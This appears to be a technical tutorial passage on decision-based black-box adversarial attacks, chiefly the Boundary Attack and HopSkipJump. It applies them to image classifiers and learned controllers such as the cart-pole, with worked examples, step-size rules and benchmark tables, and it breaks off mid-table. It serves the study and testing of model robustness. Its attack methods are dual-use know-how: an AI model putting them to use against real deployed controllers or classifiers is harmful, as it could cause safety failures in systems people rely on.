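# Black-box boundary attacks on learned controllers and the shape of their failure regions

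## Learned controllers, their inputs and what counts as a failure

A boundary attack is a method for finding inputs that make a trained model fail. The attacker only needs to know whether the model failed on each input tried. The attack starts from an input that already fails and moves along the edge of the failure region towards an ordinary input, to find a failure close to normal conditions. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first widely used version, the Boundary Attack, for image classifiers.

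A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that repeatedly maps observations to actions to control a system such as a car or a robot. How well a boundary attack can work on a controller depends on where its failing inputs lie. These inputs may fill much of the input space or very little, and they may form one connected region or many scattered ones.

### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is the cart-pole. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium, a library of test problems for reinforcement learning (training models by trial and reward), documents the usual version in *Cart Pole*. At every step the controller receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed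 force.

An episode, or one complete run, starts with four random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends in failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and in success after 500 steps. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds in OCaml's port of the environment, so a full episode lasts ten seconds. The network can be tiny; the one in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) has 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

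A typical image classifier receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and makes a single decision about those 150,528 numbers. That decision has no effect on the next picture. The cart-pole network makes up to 500 decisions in a row, each about four numbers, and every push changes the state from which the next observation comes. Engineers call this a closed loop. Errors can grow in a closed loop. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations that compound along the trajectory as a recurring theme of the field. Errors can also vanish, because the controller can correct the pole a fiftieth of a second later.

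Some controllers have many more inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies networks that play Atari games from the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. These networks take in 28,224 numbers per decision, which is much closer to the classifier's input count than to the cart-pole's.

### Three things "input" can mean

The input to an image classifier is the image, but for a controller "input" can mean at least three things, two of which have the same number of dimensions in the cart-pole.

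| Input space | One input is | Dimensions | A failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single observation | one reading of the four quantities | 4 | a wrong push |
| Initial condition | the state in which an episode starts | 4 | the pole or cart leaves its limits within 500 steps |
| Disturbance sequence | one extra force on the cart at each step | 500 | the same, from a fixed start |

The four numbers (0, 0, 0.1, 0) describe a motionless cart and pole with a tilt of 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees. Used as a single observation, they test which way the network pushes in one evaluation. Used as an initial condition, they test a whole episode, with up to 500 evaluations and the physics in between. The first test also needs a standard for the right push, which the physics does not supply. Huang, Papernot and colleagues treated the action that the unperturbed network rates highest as the correct one.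 That is reasonable for a well-trained network, but it measures changes in the network's choice more than mistakes, and one wrong push need not bring the pole down.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the initial condition as the input, which is the shape of the track for a simulated car and the starting pose of the joints for a simulated humanoid. A tester can also vary only part of the starting state. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) checks a cart-pole network over a range of starting positions and angles, so the input space has two dimensions.

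The space of disturbance sequences is the largest of the three. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, started the cart-pole from rest at the centre and let the tester add a force to the cart at every time step, so the tester chooses 500 numbers for a 500-step episode. Disturbing all four sensor readings at every step would take 2,000. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this kind of search space combinatorially large. But if the pole falls at step 80, the remaining 420 numbers have no effect, so every sequence with the same first 80 numbers fails too.

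The effect of a disturbance also depends on where it enters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates changes to what the controller observes from changes to the environment's dynamics. A false angle reading affects the pole only through the controller's reaction, whereas an extra force moves the pole directly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) includes both in one formula, where different components of the disturbance act on the observation, the system under test and the transition to the next state.

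### The failure region and its boundary

Once the tester has fixed an input space $X$, a failure criterion turns it into two parts. Write $c(x) = 1$ if input $x$ leads to a failure and $c(x) = 0$ if it does not. The function $c$ is the failure indicator. The failure region is the set of all failing inputs,

$$F = \{x \in X : c(x) = 1\},$$

and the failure boundary consists of the points that have both failing and non-failing inputs arbitrarily close by.

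The tester chooses what counts as a failure. For aircraft collision avoidance, Koren and colleagues define a failure as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The yes-or-no result often comes from applying a cut-off to a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between the planes. A boundary attack uses only the yes-or-no result.

A failing input is also not always evidence of a bad controller. Brendel and colleagues note that an input to a classifier can meet the criterion even though the model's decision makes perfect sense to a person. In the cart-pole, a start with the pole at 13 degrees fails on the first step whichever network is used. A start at 11.9 degrees with the pole swinging fast outwards is hardly better. Some of the failure region is therefore due to the physics of the cart-pole rather than the controller.

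In many systems, chance events after the start can affect whether a run fails. The standard cart-pole has none as long as the network always takes its top-rated action. Uesato and colleagues write the indicator as $c(x, Z)$, where $Z$ collects all the chance events that the tester can neither see nor control. Each initial condition then has a probability of failure, so the boundary must be defined by convention. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the observed outcomes and places the boundary where the predicted probability of failure equals one half.

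### What the attacker can observe

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights and gradients. A score-based attacker sees the numbers behind each decision, such as the probability of each class. A transfer-based attacker builds a substitute model, finds inputs that defeat it and tries them on the target. A decision-based attacker sees only the final decision.

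*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) groups the last three together as black-box attacks, so the term "black-box" alone does not specify what the attacker can see. The black-box attacks of Huang, Papernot and colleagues, for instance, were transfer attacks, which computed perturbations on one game-playing network and applied them to another. For a controller, "decision" can mean the action chosen for one observation or the verdict on a whole episode. In the second case, each query requires a full run. If the simulator also reports the pole's largest tilt, the attacker has a score as well as a verdict.

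### Small

The plainest sense of "small" is volume: the share of the input space that the failure region takes up. Another is probability, the chance that an input drawn from some distribution $p$ fails:

$$P(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[c(x)].$$

In the cart-pole task, a failure region can have a large volume but zero probability. With both velocities at zero, the starting positions and angles that Gymnasium lists as observable form a rectangle extending 4.8 units and 24 degrees either way. The permitted limits are half as wide in each direction, so they enclose a quarter of the rectangle, and starting states in the other three quarters fail at once. But the standard starting distribution never reaches beyond 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, so all of those failures have a probability of zero.

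The opposite disagreement is also possible. The standard starting range covers about 0.5% of the area within the permitted limits. A network that failed from every point in that range and recovered from everywhere else would fail on every standard start, even though its failure region would be very small by volume.

The probability of failure also depends on the input distribution chosen for the test. Moss and colleagues tested a network that detects runways from a landing aircraft, using approach angles from 1 to 7 degrees and a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. If such a network failed at every angle above 6 degrees, the failures would fill a sixth of the range but have a probability of about one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 1, the same failures would have a probability of about one in 750.

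A third measure is width. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws a "limiting ball" around a region, centred on the region's centre of gravity and just large enough to reach its farthest point. The region counts as small if the ball's radius is below a user-set value $\mathcal{R}$. Distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the ball is a cube.

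In high dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still have a tiny volume. A cube half as wide as the input space in every direction takes up a sixteenth of a four-dimensional space, but only about $3 \times 10^{-151}$ of the 500-dimensional space of disturbance sequences. Nearly every region in that space is therefore small by volume, even though almost none is narrow. For example, if a pole falls at step 80, the remaining 420 disturbances can't change the outcome, so the failure region spans the full width of the space in each of those coordinates.

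### Isolated and protruding

Two failing inputs belong to the same component of the failure region if a continuous path of failing inputs joins them. A component is isolated if no such path connects it to any other part of the failure region, even if the gap between them is very thin.

Sun and colleagues worked out a version of this for classifiers. They divide the input space into regions, each described by a set of linear inequalities, and link touching regions in a graph. They call a connected component of this graph a "small-size isolated connected component" if its limiting ball has a radius below $\mathcal{R}$. Such a component is an island, a patch that the network assigns to one class but that is cut off from the rest of that class.

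Their other type of suspect region, a protruding region, is a spike of one class that is still attached to the rest of that class but reaches into territory where another class is correct. To detect it, they draw the limiting ball around a single region and measure how much of the ball the network assigns to the same class. The region counts as protruding if that share is below a threshold $r$ and the region is not already a small island. They used $r = 0.2$ on images of handwritten digits, so other classes have to fill more than four fifths of the ball. The test is purely geometric and doesn't use the correct label, so it would also flag a thin region that the network classifies correctly.

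The distinction also applies to controllers if "failing" replaces the class. Suppose a cart-pole network drops the pole from some starts at a tilt of around 3 degrees. If a corridor of failing starts connects these to the unrecoverable tilts beyond 12 degrees, the failures form a protruding tongue, and an attacker who begins at an unrecoverable tilt can follow it inwards. If successful starts surround them, the failures form an island, and the attacker has to begin on it or jump to it.

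### Why neither property implies the other

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a software fault by its failure rate, the share of all inputs that fail, and its failure pattern, the shape and location of the failing inputs. The usual patterns are the block, the strip and the point. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes a block pattern as one or a few compact regions and a strip pattern as long and narrow. Studies of conventional programs found blocks and strips more often than scattered points, though that is weak evidence about neural networks.

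A small failure region need not be split into separate parts, since even a very thin strip can run unbroken from one side of the input space to the other. A disconnected failure region can also be large. If the cart starts at rest at the centre of its track and only the starting angle varies, tilts between 12 and 24 degrees fail on both the left and the right. These failures form two separate intervals, each covering a quarter of the observable range.

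If the starting position also varies, starts with the cart beyond 2.4 units fail at every angle, and they connect the failures at left-hand tilts to those at right-hand tilts. The two failure regions are then parts of a single frame around the permitted rectangle. Regions that look separate on a two-dimensional plot of a controller's failures may likewise be connected through a dimension that the plot leaves out.

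The failure threshold can also change the number of failure regions. One of Moss and colleagues' test problems uses Himmelblau's function, a standard test surface over the plane with four valleys that all reach down to zero. A point counts as failing if the surface there is no higher than 15. This gives three failure regions, because two of the valleys merge across a ridge of height 13.3. Lowering the threshold to 13 gives four smaller regions.

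## How the Boundary Attack works

Earlier attacks on image classifiers started from a normal image and changed it until the model got it wrong. Brendel and colleagues' attack starts from an input the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the normal image by trial and error. It proposes a small random move, keeps the move if the new input still fails, and discards it otherwise.

### One step of the walk

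Let $o$ be the nominal input, $x$ the current failing input and $r = \|x - o\|$ the straight-line distance between them. If any wrong class will do, Brendel and colleagues get the first $x$ by drawing every pixel at random between 0 and 255, redrawing until the model misclassifies the result. If they want a particular wrong class, they start from a real image of that class. Either start is easy to find for an image classifier, but a failing start can be hard to find for a good controller.

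Each step then proposes a random move $\eta$ that keeps the input within its permitted range and satisfies two constraints:

$$\|\eta\| = \delta r, \qquad r - \|x + \eta - o\| = \epsilon r.$$

The first constraint sets the length of the move and the second sets how much closer it brings the input to $o$. Both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are fractions of the remaining distance, so the same settings give shorter steps as the walk closes in. Moves that meet both constraints exactly are hard to sample, so Brendel and colleagues build an approximate one:

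1. Draw a vector of independent, normally distributed numbers, scale it to length $\delta r$ and add it to $x$.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius $r$ around $o$. The input has now moved sideways, at a constant distance from the nominal input.
3. Move it straight towards $o$ by $\epsilon r$.

If the point after the third operation still fails, it becomes the new $x$. Otherwise, $x$ stays the same and the attack draws another direction. The distance therefore never increases, and the attacker can stop at any time with a valid failure.

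*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a batched version that draws several candidates from the same $x$ and keeps the closest one that fails. This suits a target that can evaluate many inputs in parallel.

### The step-size rules

Brendel and colleagues query the model at the sideways point before moving inward, and track the share of these points that still fail. They reduce $\delta$ if the share is well below one half and increase it if the share is close to one half or higher.

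The attack aims for about half of its sideways steps to land in the failure region, because that is the share expected where the boundary is flat. If $x$ lies on a flat stretch of the boundary, each sideways direction is as likely as its opposite, and one of the two leads into the failure region while the other leads out. If the failure region instead narrows to a tip at $x$, steps in both directions leave it and the share falls towards zero. Shorter steps help because a smooth surface is closer to flat at a smaller scale. The attacker can therefore use the share to judge, from yes-or-no answers alone, whether the boundary is roughly flat over the length of one step.

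This test is rough. If $x$ is still deep inside the failure region, nearly all sideways points fail whatever the shape of the boundary, although longer steps are the right response there anyway. The share of sideways points that fail can also drop on a perfectly flat boundary, and a short calculation shows when.

Take a flat boundary with $o$ on the other side of it. Let $\alpha$ be the angle at $o$ between the line to $x$ and the shortest line to the boundary, so that $\alpha = 0$ when $x$ is the closest failing point. Some sideways direction leads most directly into the failure region. Let $q$ be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one the attack has drawn. For small steps, the final point still fails if

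$$\epsilon \le \delta\, q \tan\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2.$$

The first term on the right is the room gained by moving sideways into the failure region. The second term is the room lost because the sphere around $o$ curves away from the flat boundary. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the condition for the sideways point alone, $q \ge \delta / (2\tan\alpha)$. When $\delta$ is small enough, almost half of all directions satisfy this condition. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, no direction satisfies it unless $\delta$ also shrinks, and the largest possible $\epsilon$ then shrinks too.

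Brendel and colleagues adjust the inward step size $\epsilon$ according to how often inward moves succeed, reducing it when too few succeed and increasing it when too many do. They treat the attack as converged when $\epsilon$ goes to zero. At that point the walk has reached a local minimum, a failure from which no small move leads to a closer one, though it may not be the closest failure overall.

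The inequality also explains why the attack is slow on images. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a $q$ of around $1/\sqrt{d}$. With the best choice of $\delta$, the largest inward step is then about $\tan^2\alpha / (2d)$ of the remaining distance. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $\alpha = 45^\circ$, that is about one part in 300,000. In two dimensions, $q$ is always 1 or −1, so an inward step can be a sizeable fraction of the distance.

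Implementations differ in the details:

- Foolbox, a library that contains the authors' reference implementation, starts both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5, and stops when $\epsilon$ falls below $10^{-7}$. On a flat boundary and a 224 by 224 image, that threshold corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees, where $x$ is only about 1.5% farther away than the closest failure. But Foolbox also stops after 25,000 steps by default, which can be long before convergence.
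- ARES, another library of attacks, has a rule that enlarges the steps when more than 50% of trials succeed and shrinks them when fewer than 20% do. Its published code never adds any results to the records that this rule reads, so the steps in fact keep their initial sizes.
- *Guessing Smart* (2018) sets the sideways step to 0.05 and the inward step to 0.002, and reports that the attack then gets stuck less often.

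### What the attack needs from the target

The attack needs only the failure indicator $c(x)$. It tries many random directions to make up for having no gradient to show which way to move and no score to show how close a point is to failing. The failure criterion can therefore be any yes-or-no test, as long as the attacker can find one input that meets it. Brendel and colleagues' examples include the correct class dropping out of the model's top few guesses and, for speech recognition, a limit on the word error rate. For a controller that balances a pole, the criterion could be that the pole falls within 500 steps.

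The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so it is useful against models whose gradients are misleading. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a classifier to give output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients almost vanish. Gradient-based attacks then fail, even though a small change to the input may still cause a wrong answer. Brendel and colleagues attacked distilled and ordinary networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The Fast Gradient Sign Method, a simple gradient attack, failed on both distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded.

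The median squared distance the Boundary Attack needed on MNIST rose from 0.0036 for the ordinary network to 0.0042 for the distilled one. The paper describes the distances as fairly similar, which is true for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the median squared distance more than doubled, so the distance itself grew by about 50%. Distillation may have moved the boundary a little there, or made it harder for the attack to follow.

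The researchers also attacked two commercial image-recognition models from the company Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. Clarifai returns confidence scores with its answers, but the attack did not use them. A few of the resulting images were as close to the originals as those in the laboratory tests. Most were much farther away, and some had slightly visible noise.

### The original results

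For the main comparison, Brendel and colleagues used 1,000 randomly drawn images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image they measured the squared distance between the original and the failing version, divided by the number of input values $N$. An attack's score was the median over all images:

$$S = \operatorname*{median}_i \; \frac{1}{N}\|\eta_i\|^2.$$

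Here $\eta_i$ is the total change to image $i$, and a lower score means the failures are closer to the original images. The comparison attacks had full access to the gradients. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves to the nearest class boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a long optimisation that trades off the size of the change against the margin by which the model scores the correct class above the others. The table gives the 2017 results for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, when any wrong class counted as a failure. Pass counts are averages over 20 images.

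| Attack | Median squared distance | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 7 | 37 |
| Boundary Attack | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 16,000 | 16,000 |

A forward pass gives the model's output for one input, so it corresponds to one query. A backward pass computes a gradient. Once square roots are taken, the Boundary Attack's distance is about 15% larger than DeepFool's and about a third smaller than Carlini–Wagner's. The attack reached this distance without gradients, but it used about 170,000 times as many forward passes as DeepFool.

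The Boundary Attack found closer failures than DeepFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but DeepFool found closer ones on all three ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack also beat Carlini–Wagner everywhere except on MNIST. When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, Carlini–Wagner found closer failures than the Boundary Attack in all three tests. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with its default settings, so tuning might have improved its results.

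In a later comparison, the Boundary Attack did worse than Carlini–Wagner, reversing the 2017 order. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, attacked ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images and found an average distance of 2.02 for the Boundary Attack and 1.53 for Carlini–Wagner. These are averages of unsquared distances, so they can't be compared directly with the 2017 medians.

The number of queries has been the main complaint since then. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls the method pioneering but blames its very low efficiency on its blind search. However, the attack needs the full 1.2 million queries only to converge. Brendel and colleagues found that the distance falls steeply at first, and that one targeted attack had removed every visible trace of its starting image after about 10,000 queries.

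Newer methods need far fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks at budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries and notes that most methods since the Boundary Attack still begin with an input that meets the attacker's goal and then refine it. HopSkipJump, for example, replaces the blind sideways step with an estimate of the boundary's direction. Starting from a failure also helps attackers who have gradients. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) presents an attack that follows the boundary in the same way but uses gradients to choose each step.

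### A walk in two dimensions

Suppose an input consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The nominal input is (0.2, 0.5), and the only failures lie in a disc of radius 0.05 centred at (0.7, 0.5). The closest failure is (0.65, 0.5), at a distance of 0.45. The attacker doesn't know where the disc is, but has found one failing input at (0.70, 0.54), which is 0.5016 from the nominal input.

The "sphere" around the nominal input is a circle here, so a sideways step can only go up or down along it. Both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ start at 0.05, which is larger than usual, to keep the example short.

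| Trial | Sideways point | Fails? | Inward point | Fails? | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, up | (0.697, 0.565) | no | not tried | – | 0.5016 |
| 2, down | (0.701, 0.515) | yes | (0.676, 0.514) | yes | 0.4765 |
| 3, up | (0.675, 0.538) | yes | (0.651, 0.536) | no | 0.4765 |
| 4, down | (0.676, 0.490) | yes | (0.653, 0.491) | yes | 0.4527 |
| 5, up | (0.652, 0.514) | yes | (0.630, 0.513) | no | 0.4527 |
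| 6, down | (0.652, 0.468) | no | not tried | – | 0.4527 |

In trial 1 the sideways step crosses the disc's upper edge, so the attack rejects it after one query. Trial 2 steps in the opposite direction, and the controller fails at both the sideways and the inward point, so the attack accepts the move. In trial 3 the sideways point is inside the disc, but the disc narrows toward the nominal input and the inward step lands outside it, which is why the second query is necessary.

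After trial 4, no move with these settings can succeed, because an inward step of 5% from 0.4527 would end at a distance of 0.4301, and there are no failures closer than 0.45. Trials 5 and 6 are unsuccessful for this reason, and every further trial would be too until the rules reduce the step sizes.

Suppose the rules have brought $\delta$ down to 0.02 and $\epsilon$ to 0.005. A step up now leads to (0.653, 0.500), and a step inwards from there leads to (0.650, 0.500). Both points fail, and the distance drops to 0.4504. The walk has used twelve queries, not counting the rejected trials needed to shrink the steps, and is within 0.1% of the smallest possible distance. Further gains are tiny. The circle of radius 0.45 around the nominal input touches the disc at only one point, so the closer the walk gets to that point, the shorter a sideways step has to be to stay inside the disc. Both step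 sizes go to zero and the attack stops.

### A second failing disc

Adding another failing disc of radius 0.05, centred at (0.35, 0.7), puts the closest failure 0.20 from the nominal input, since the disc's centre is 0.25 away. The walk from (0.70, 0.54) follows the same path as before and still ends 0.45 from the nominal input. Using 0.45 as the distance to the nearest failure would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

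If the attack queries the sideways point first and takes the inward step only if that point fails, as Brendel and colleagues describe, the walk can't cross from the first disc to the second with any choice of step sizes. A sideways step keeps the current distance from the nominal input. That distance is at least 0.45 anywhere in the first disc, and no point of the second disc is more than 0.30 away, so a sideways point that fails must lie in the first disc. The inward step then follows a straight line towards the nominal input, and no such line from the first disc passes through the second.

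Some versions, including the code in ARES, only query the point after both moves. A jump is then possible, but a single trial would have to turn by at least 36 degrees around the nominal input and cut the distance by at least a third. This would take a $\delta$ of about 0.72, compared with the usual 0.01. Seen from the nominal input, the first disc is less than 12 degrees wide, so any larger sideways step leaves it. The step-size rule reduces $\delta$ after repeated failures, which makes a jump even less likely.

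One run of the attack therefore explores one component of the failure region, except where the gap to another component is shorter than a step. At a distance of 0.5 and with $\delta = 0.01$, a sideways step covers 0.005, so a walk could cross a gap of 0.001 if a closer failure lay on the other side. The two components would be strictly isolated, but the gap might make little difference to the attack.

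A run need not explore all of its component either. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, illustrate how attacks get trapped with a toy model in which the target class is everything above the curve

$$z_2 = (z_1 - 2)(z_1 - 1)^2(z_1 + 1)^3.$$

The region above a continuous curve is always connected. This one has two tongues that reach down to about −2.05 and −2.93, with a ridge between them that rises to zero. If the nominal input lies below the curve, a walk that enters the wrong tongue would have to climb back over the ridge to reach the other, and the attack never moves away from the nominal input. Two runs that end in different places are therefore weak evidence that the failure region is disconnected. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) similarly distinguishes between estimating where the boundary lies near a given image,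 which such attacks do, and the topology of a region, which is a global question.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the starting point matters for real classifiers. Brendel and colleagues described their attack as very stable with respect to its start, after ten runs on one image led to two different end points at similar distances from it. Vo and colleagues tested this more systematically on CIFAR-10, with particular wrong classes as targets. For many pairs of original and starting images, the Boundary Attack was still not close enough to the original after 50,000 queries, and the distance it reached depended heavily on the starting image. The results probably differ partly because a targeted attack is harder, since it has only one class's region to work in.

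Starting the Boundary Attack more than once can improve the result. Xiao and colleagues ran it from 30 starting directions, regularly replacing the worst candidates with new ones close to the best. The average distance fell from 1.13 to 0.99 on MNIST and from 0.15 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10, but the attack used more than ten times as many queries.

In the two-disc example, restarts work well because the discs are equally large. Half of the random failing starts land in the closer disc, so five starts all miss it only about 3% of the time. If the closer disc had a radius of 0.005 instead, only one failing start in 101 would land in it, and the attacker would need nearly 13,000 random inputs on average to hit it.

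## Estimating the boundary's direction from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards every step that leaves the failure region, although each of those queries identifies another non-failing point. HopSkipJump, the attack introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses this information. It tests many points around a single boundary point, estimates from the answers which way the failure region lies, and takes one long step in that direction.

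### One round of HopSkipJump

A round starts with a failing input $\tilde x$ and the nominal input $o$, each with $d$ values.

1. **Binary search.** The attack tests the midpoint between $\tilde x$ and $o$, keeps the half whose two ends have different outcomes, and repeats. It stops when the remaining piece is no longer than $d^{-3/2}$ of the original line, and takes the failing end as its boundary point $x$. For a 224 by 224 colour image this takes 26 queries.
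2. **Probes.** It draws $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length one and tests the points $x + \delta u_b$. The probe radius $\delta$ is the distance from $\tilde x$ to $o$ divided by $d$. Let $\phi_b = 1$ if probe $b$ fails and $\phi_b = -1$ if it doesn't.
3. **Estimate of the normal.** The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary, here pointing into the failure region. The attack estimates it as

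$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b, \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b.$$

4. **Step.** It moves from $x$ in the direction of $\hat g$. In round $t$ the first step it tries has length $\|x - o\|/\sqrt{t}$, and it halves this length until the new point fails. That point is the next $\tilde x$.

The sum works because failing probes tend to point into the failure region and the others tend to point out of it. Adding the failing probes and subtracting the others mostly cancels their components along the boundary and leaves the direction into the region.

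The term $\bar\phi$ is the baseline correction. The binary search always stops on the failing side, so $x$ lies slightly inside the failure region and more than half of the probes may fail. A plain sum of $\phi_b u_b$ would then include the average direction of the probes, which is random. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance of the estimate when the imbalance between the two outcomes exceeds about $1/\sqrt{B}$.

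The attack uses $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$, so its estimates improve in later rounds. A tester can run most of the queries in parallel because they come in batches.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a version with exact gradients converges if the step length shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$ but slower than $1/t$. It converges to a point where the line from $o$ meets the boundary at a right angle, which needn't be the closest failure. The attack itself uses $1/\sqrt{t}$, just outside the range the proof covers. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack, started from an arbitrary image of the target class, may get trapped in a bad local minimum.

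### An estimate from five probes

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the nominal input is (0.2, 0.5) and the failures fill a disc of radius 0.05 around (0.7, 0.5). The attacker starts from the failing input (0.70, 0.54). A binary search towards the nominal input ends at the boundary point (0.667, 0.537), which is 0.468 from the nominal input.

The default probe radius would be 0.25 here. That would put every probe outside a disc only 0.1 wide, so the example uses 0.01.

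| Probe direction | Point tested | Fails? | Weight $\phi_b - \bar\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.677, 0.537) | yes | 0.4 |
| (0, −1) | (0.667, 0.527) | yes | 0.4 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.661, 0.529) | yes | 0.4 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.675, 0.531) | yes | 0.4 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.659, 0.543) | no | −1.6 |

Four probes fail and one doesn't, so $\bar\phi = 0.6$. The weighted sum is (1.76, −1.92), and dividing by $B - 1 = 4$ gives (0.44, −0.48), which points to the right and 47.5 degrees downwards. The true normal points at the centre of the disc, 48.3 degrees downwards. Without the baseline, the sum is (2, −3), which points 56.3 degrees downwards. That is too steep because these five directions happen to lean downwards on average. Another draw of five directions could easily give a worse estimate.

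Steps of 0.468, 0.234 and 0.117 all overshoot the disc. A step of 0.059 lands inside it, at (0.706, 0.494), and a binary search from there ends about 0.450 from the nominal input, practically at the closest failure. With nine halvings in each binary search, the whole process takes 27 queries. The Boundary Attack got equally close with twelve queries plus the rejected trials that shrank its steps, so estimating the normal saves few or no queries in two dimensions.

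The estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true normal. For a sharp boundary and error-free answers it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \left(1 + \frac{\pi (d-1)}{2B}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

With 100 probes, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is about 0.98 for the four inputs of a cart-pole, 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The last estimate is almost perpendicular to the true normal, but its cosine is still about eight times the typical cosine of a single random direction. The attack repeats the process for many rounds.

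### The 2019 comparison

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and Opt, an attack from 2018 that tries to find the direction in which the boundary is nearest. The table gives their results for a 20-layer ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as median straight-line distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Any wrong class, 1,000 queries | Any wrong class, 20,000 queries | Chosen class, 1,000 queries | Chosen class, 20,000 queries |
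|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 0.27 | 7.83 | 0.59 |
| Opt | 2.07 | 0.29 | 8.21 | 1.06 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.13 | 2.53 | 0.21 |

When any wrong class counted as a success, HopSkipJump reached a distance of 0.21 after 5,000 queries, closer than either of the other two attacks got after 20,000. A distance of 0.56 amounts to less than 3 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value. When the attack had to produce a chosen class, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients. On ImageNet it had not converged after 25,000 queries.

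### Flat and curved boundaries

*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) lists seven new decision-based attacks from the two years after March 2019. These attacks and their successors differ mostly in what they assume about the boundary's shape.

If the boundary is flat, the closest failure to the nominal input lies in the direction of the boundary's normal. GeoDA and the untargeted version of qFool therefore estimate the normal at a boundary point, then search from the nominal input in that direction. *GeoDA* (2020) justifies this by observing that the boundaries of deep networks curve little near data samples. It also proves that the attack converges to the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, and derives how to divide a query budget among the rounds.

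SurFree (2020) searches along a semicircle instead of a line. The semicircle's diameter runs from the nominal input to the current boundary point. Any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so if the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it where a line from the nominal input meets it at a right angle. That point is the closest failure in the semicircle's plane. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that SurFree picks this plane at random, so it doesn't need to estimate a normal.

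*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) uses the same semicircle but places it in the plane that contains the estimated normal. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the nominal input than the current boundary point, so a round can't increase the distance, however the boundary curves. CGBA first moves a long way round the semicircle to find a point that doesn't fail, then bisects the angle.

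CGBA-H, a variant for sharply curved boundaries, starts with half the angle between the current direction and the normal, and keeps halving it until it finds a failing point. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the nominal input. Both variants probe only with low-frequency patterns, which reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to 9,408.

The table gives their median distances for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. GeoDA and SurFree don't handle chosen classes.

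| Attack | Any wrong class, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Chosen class, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
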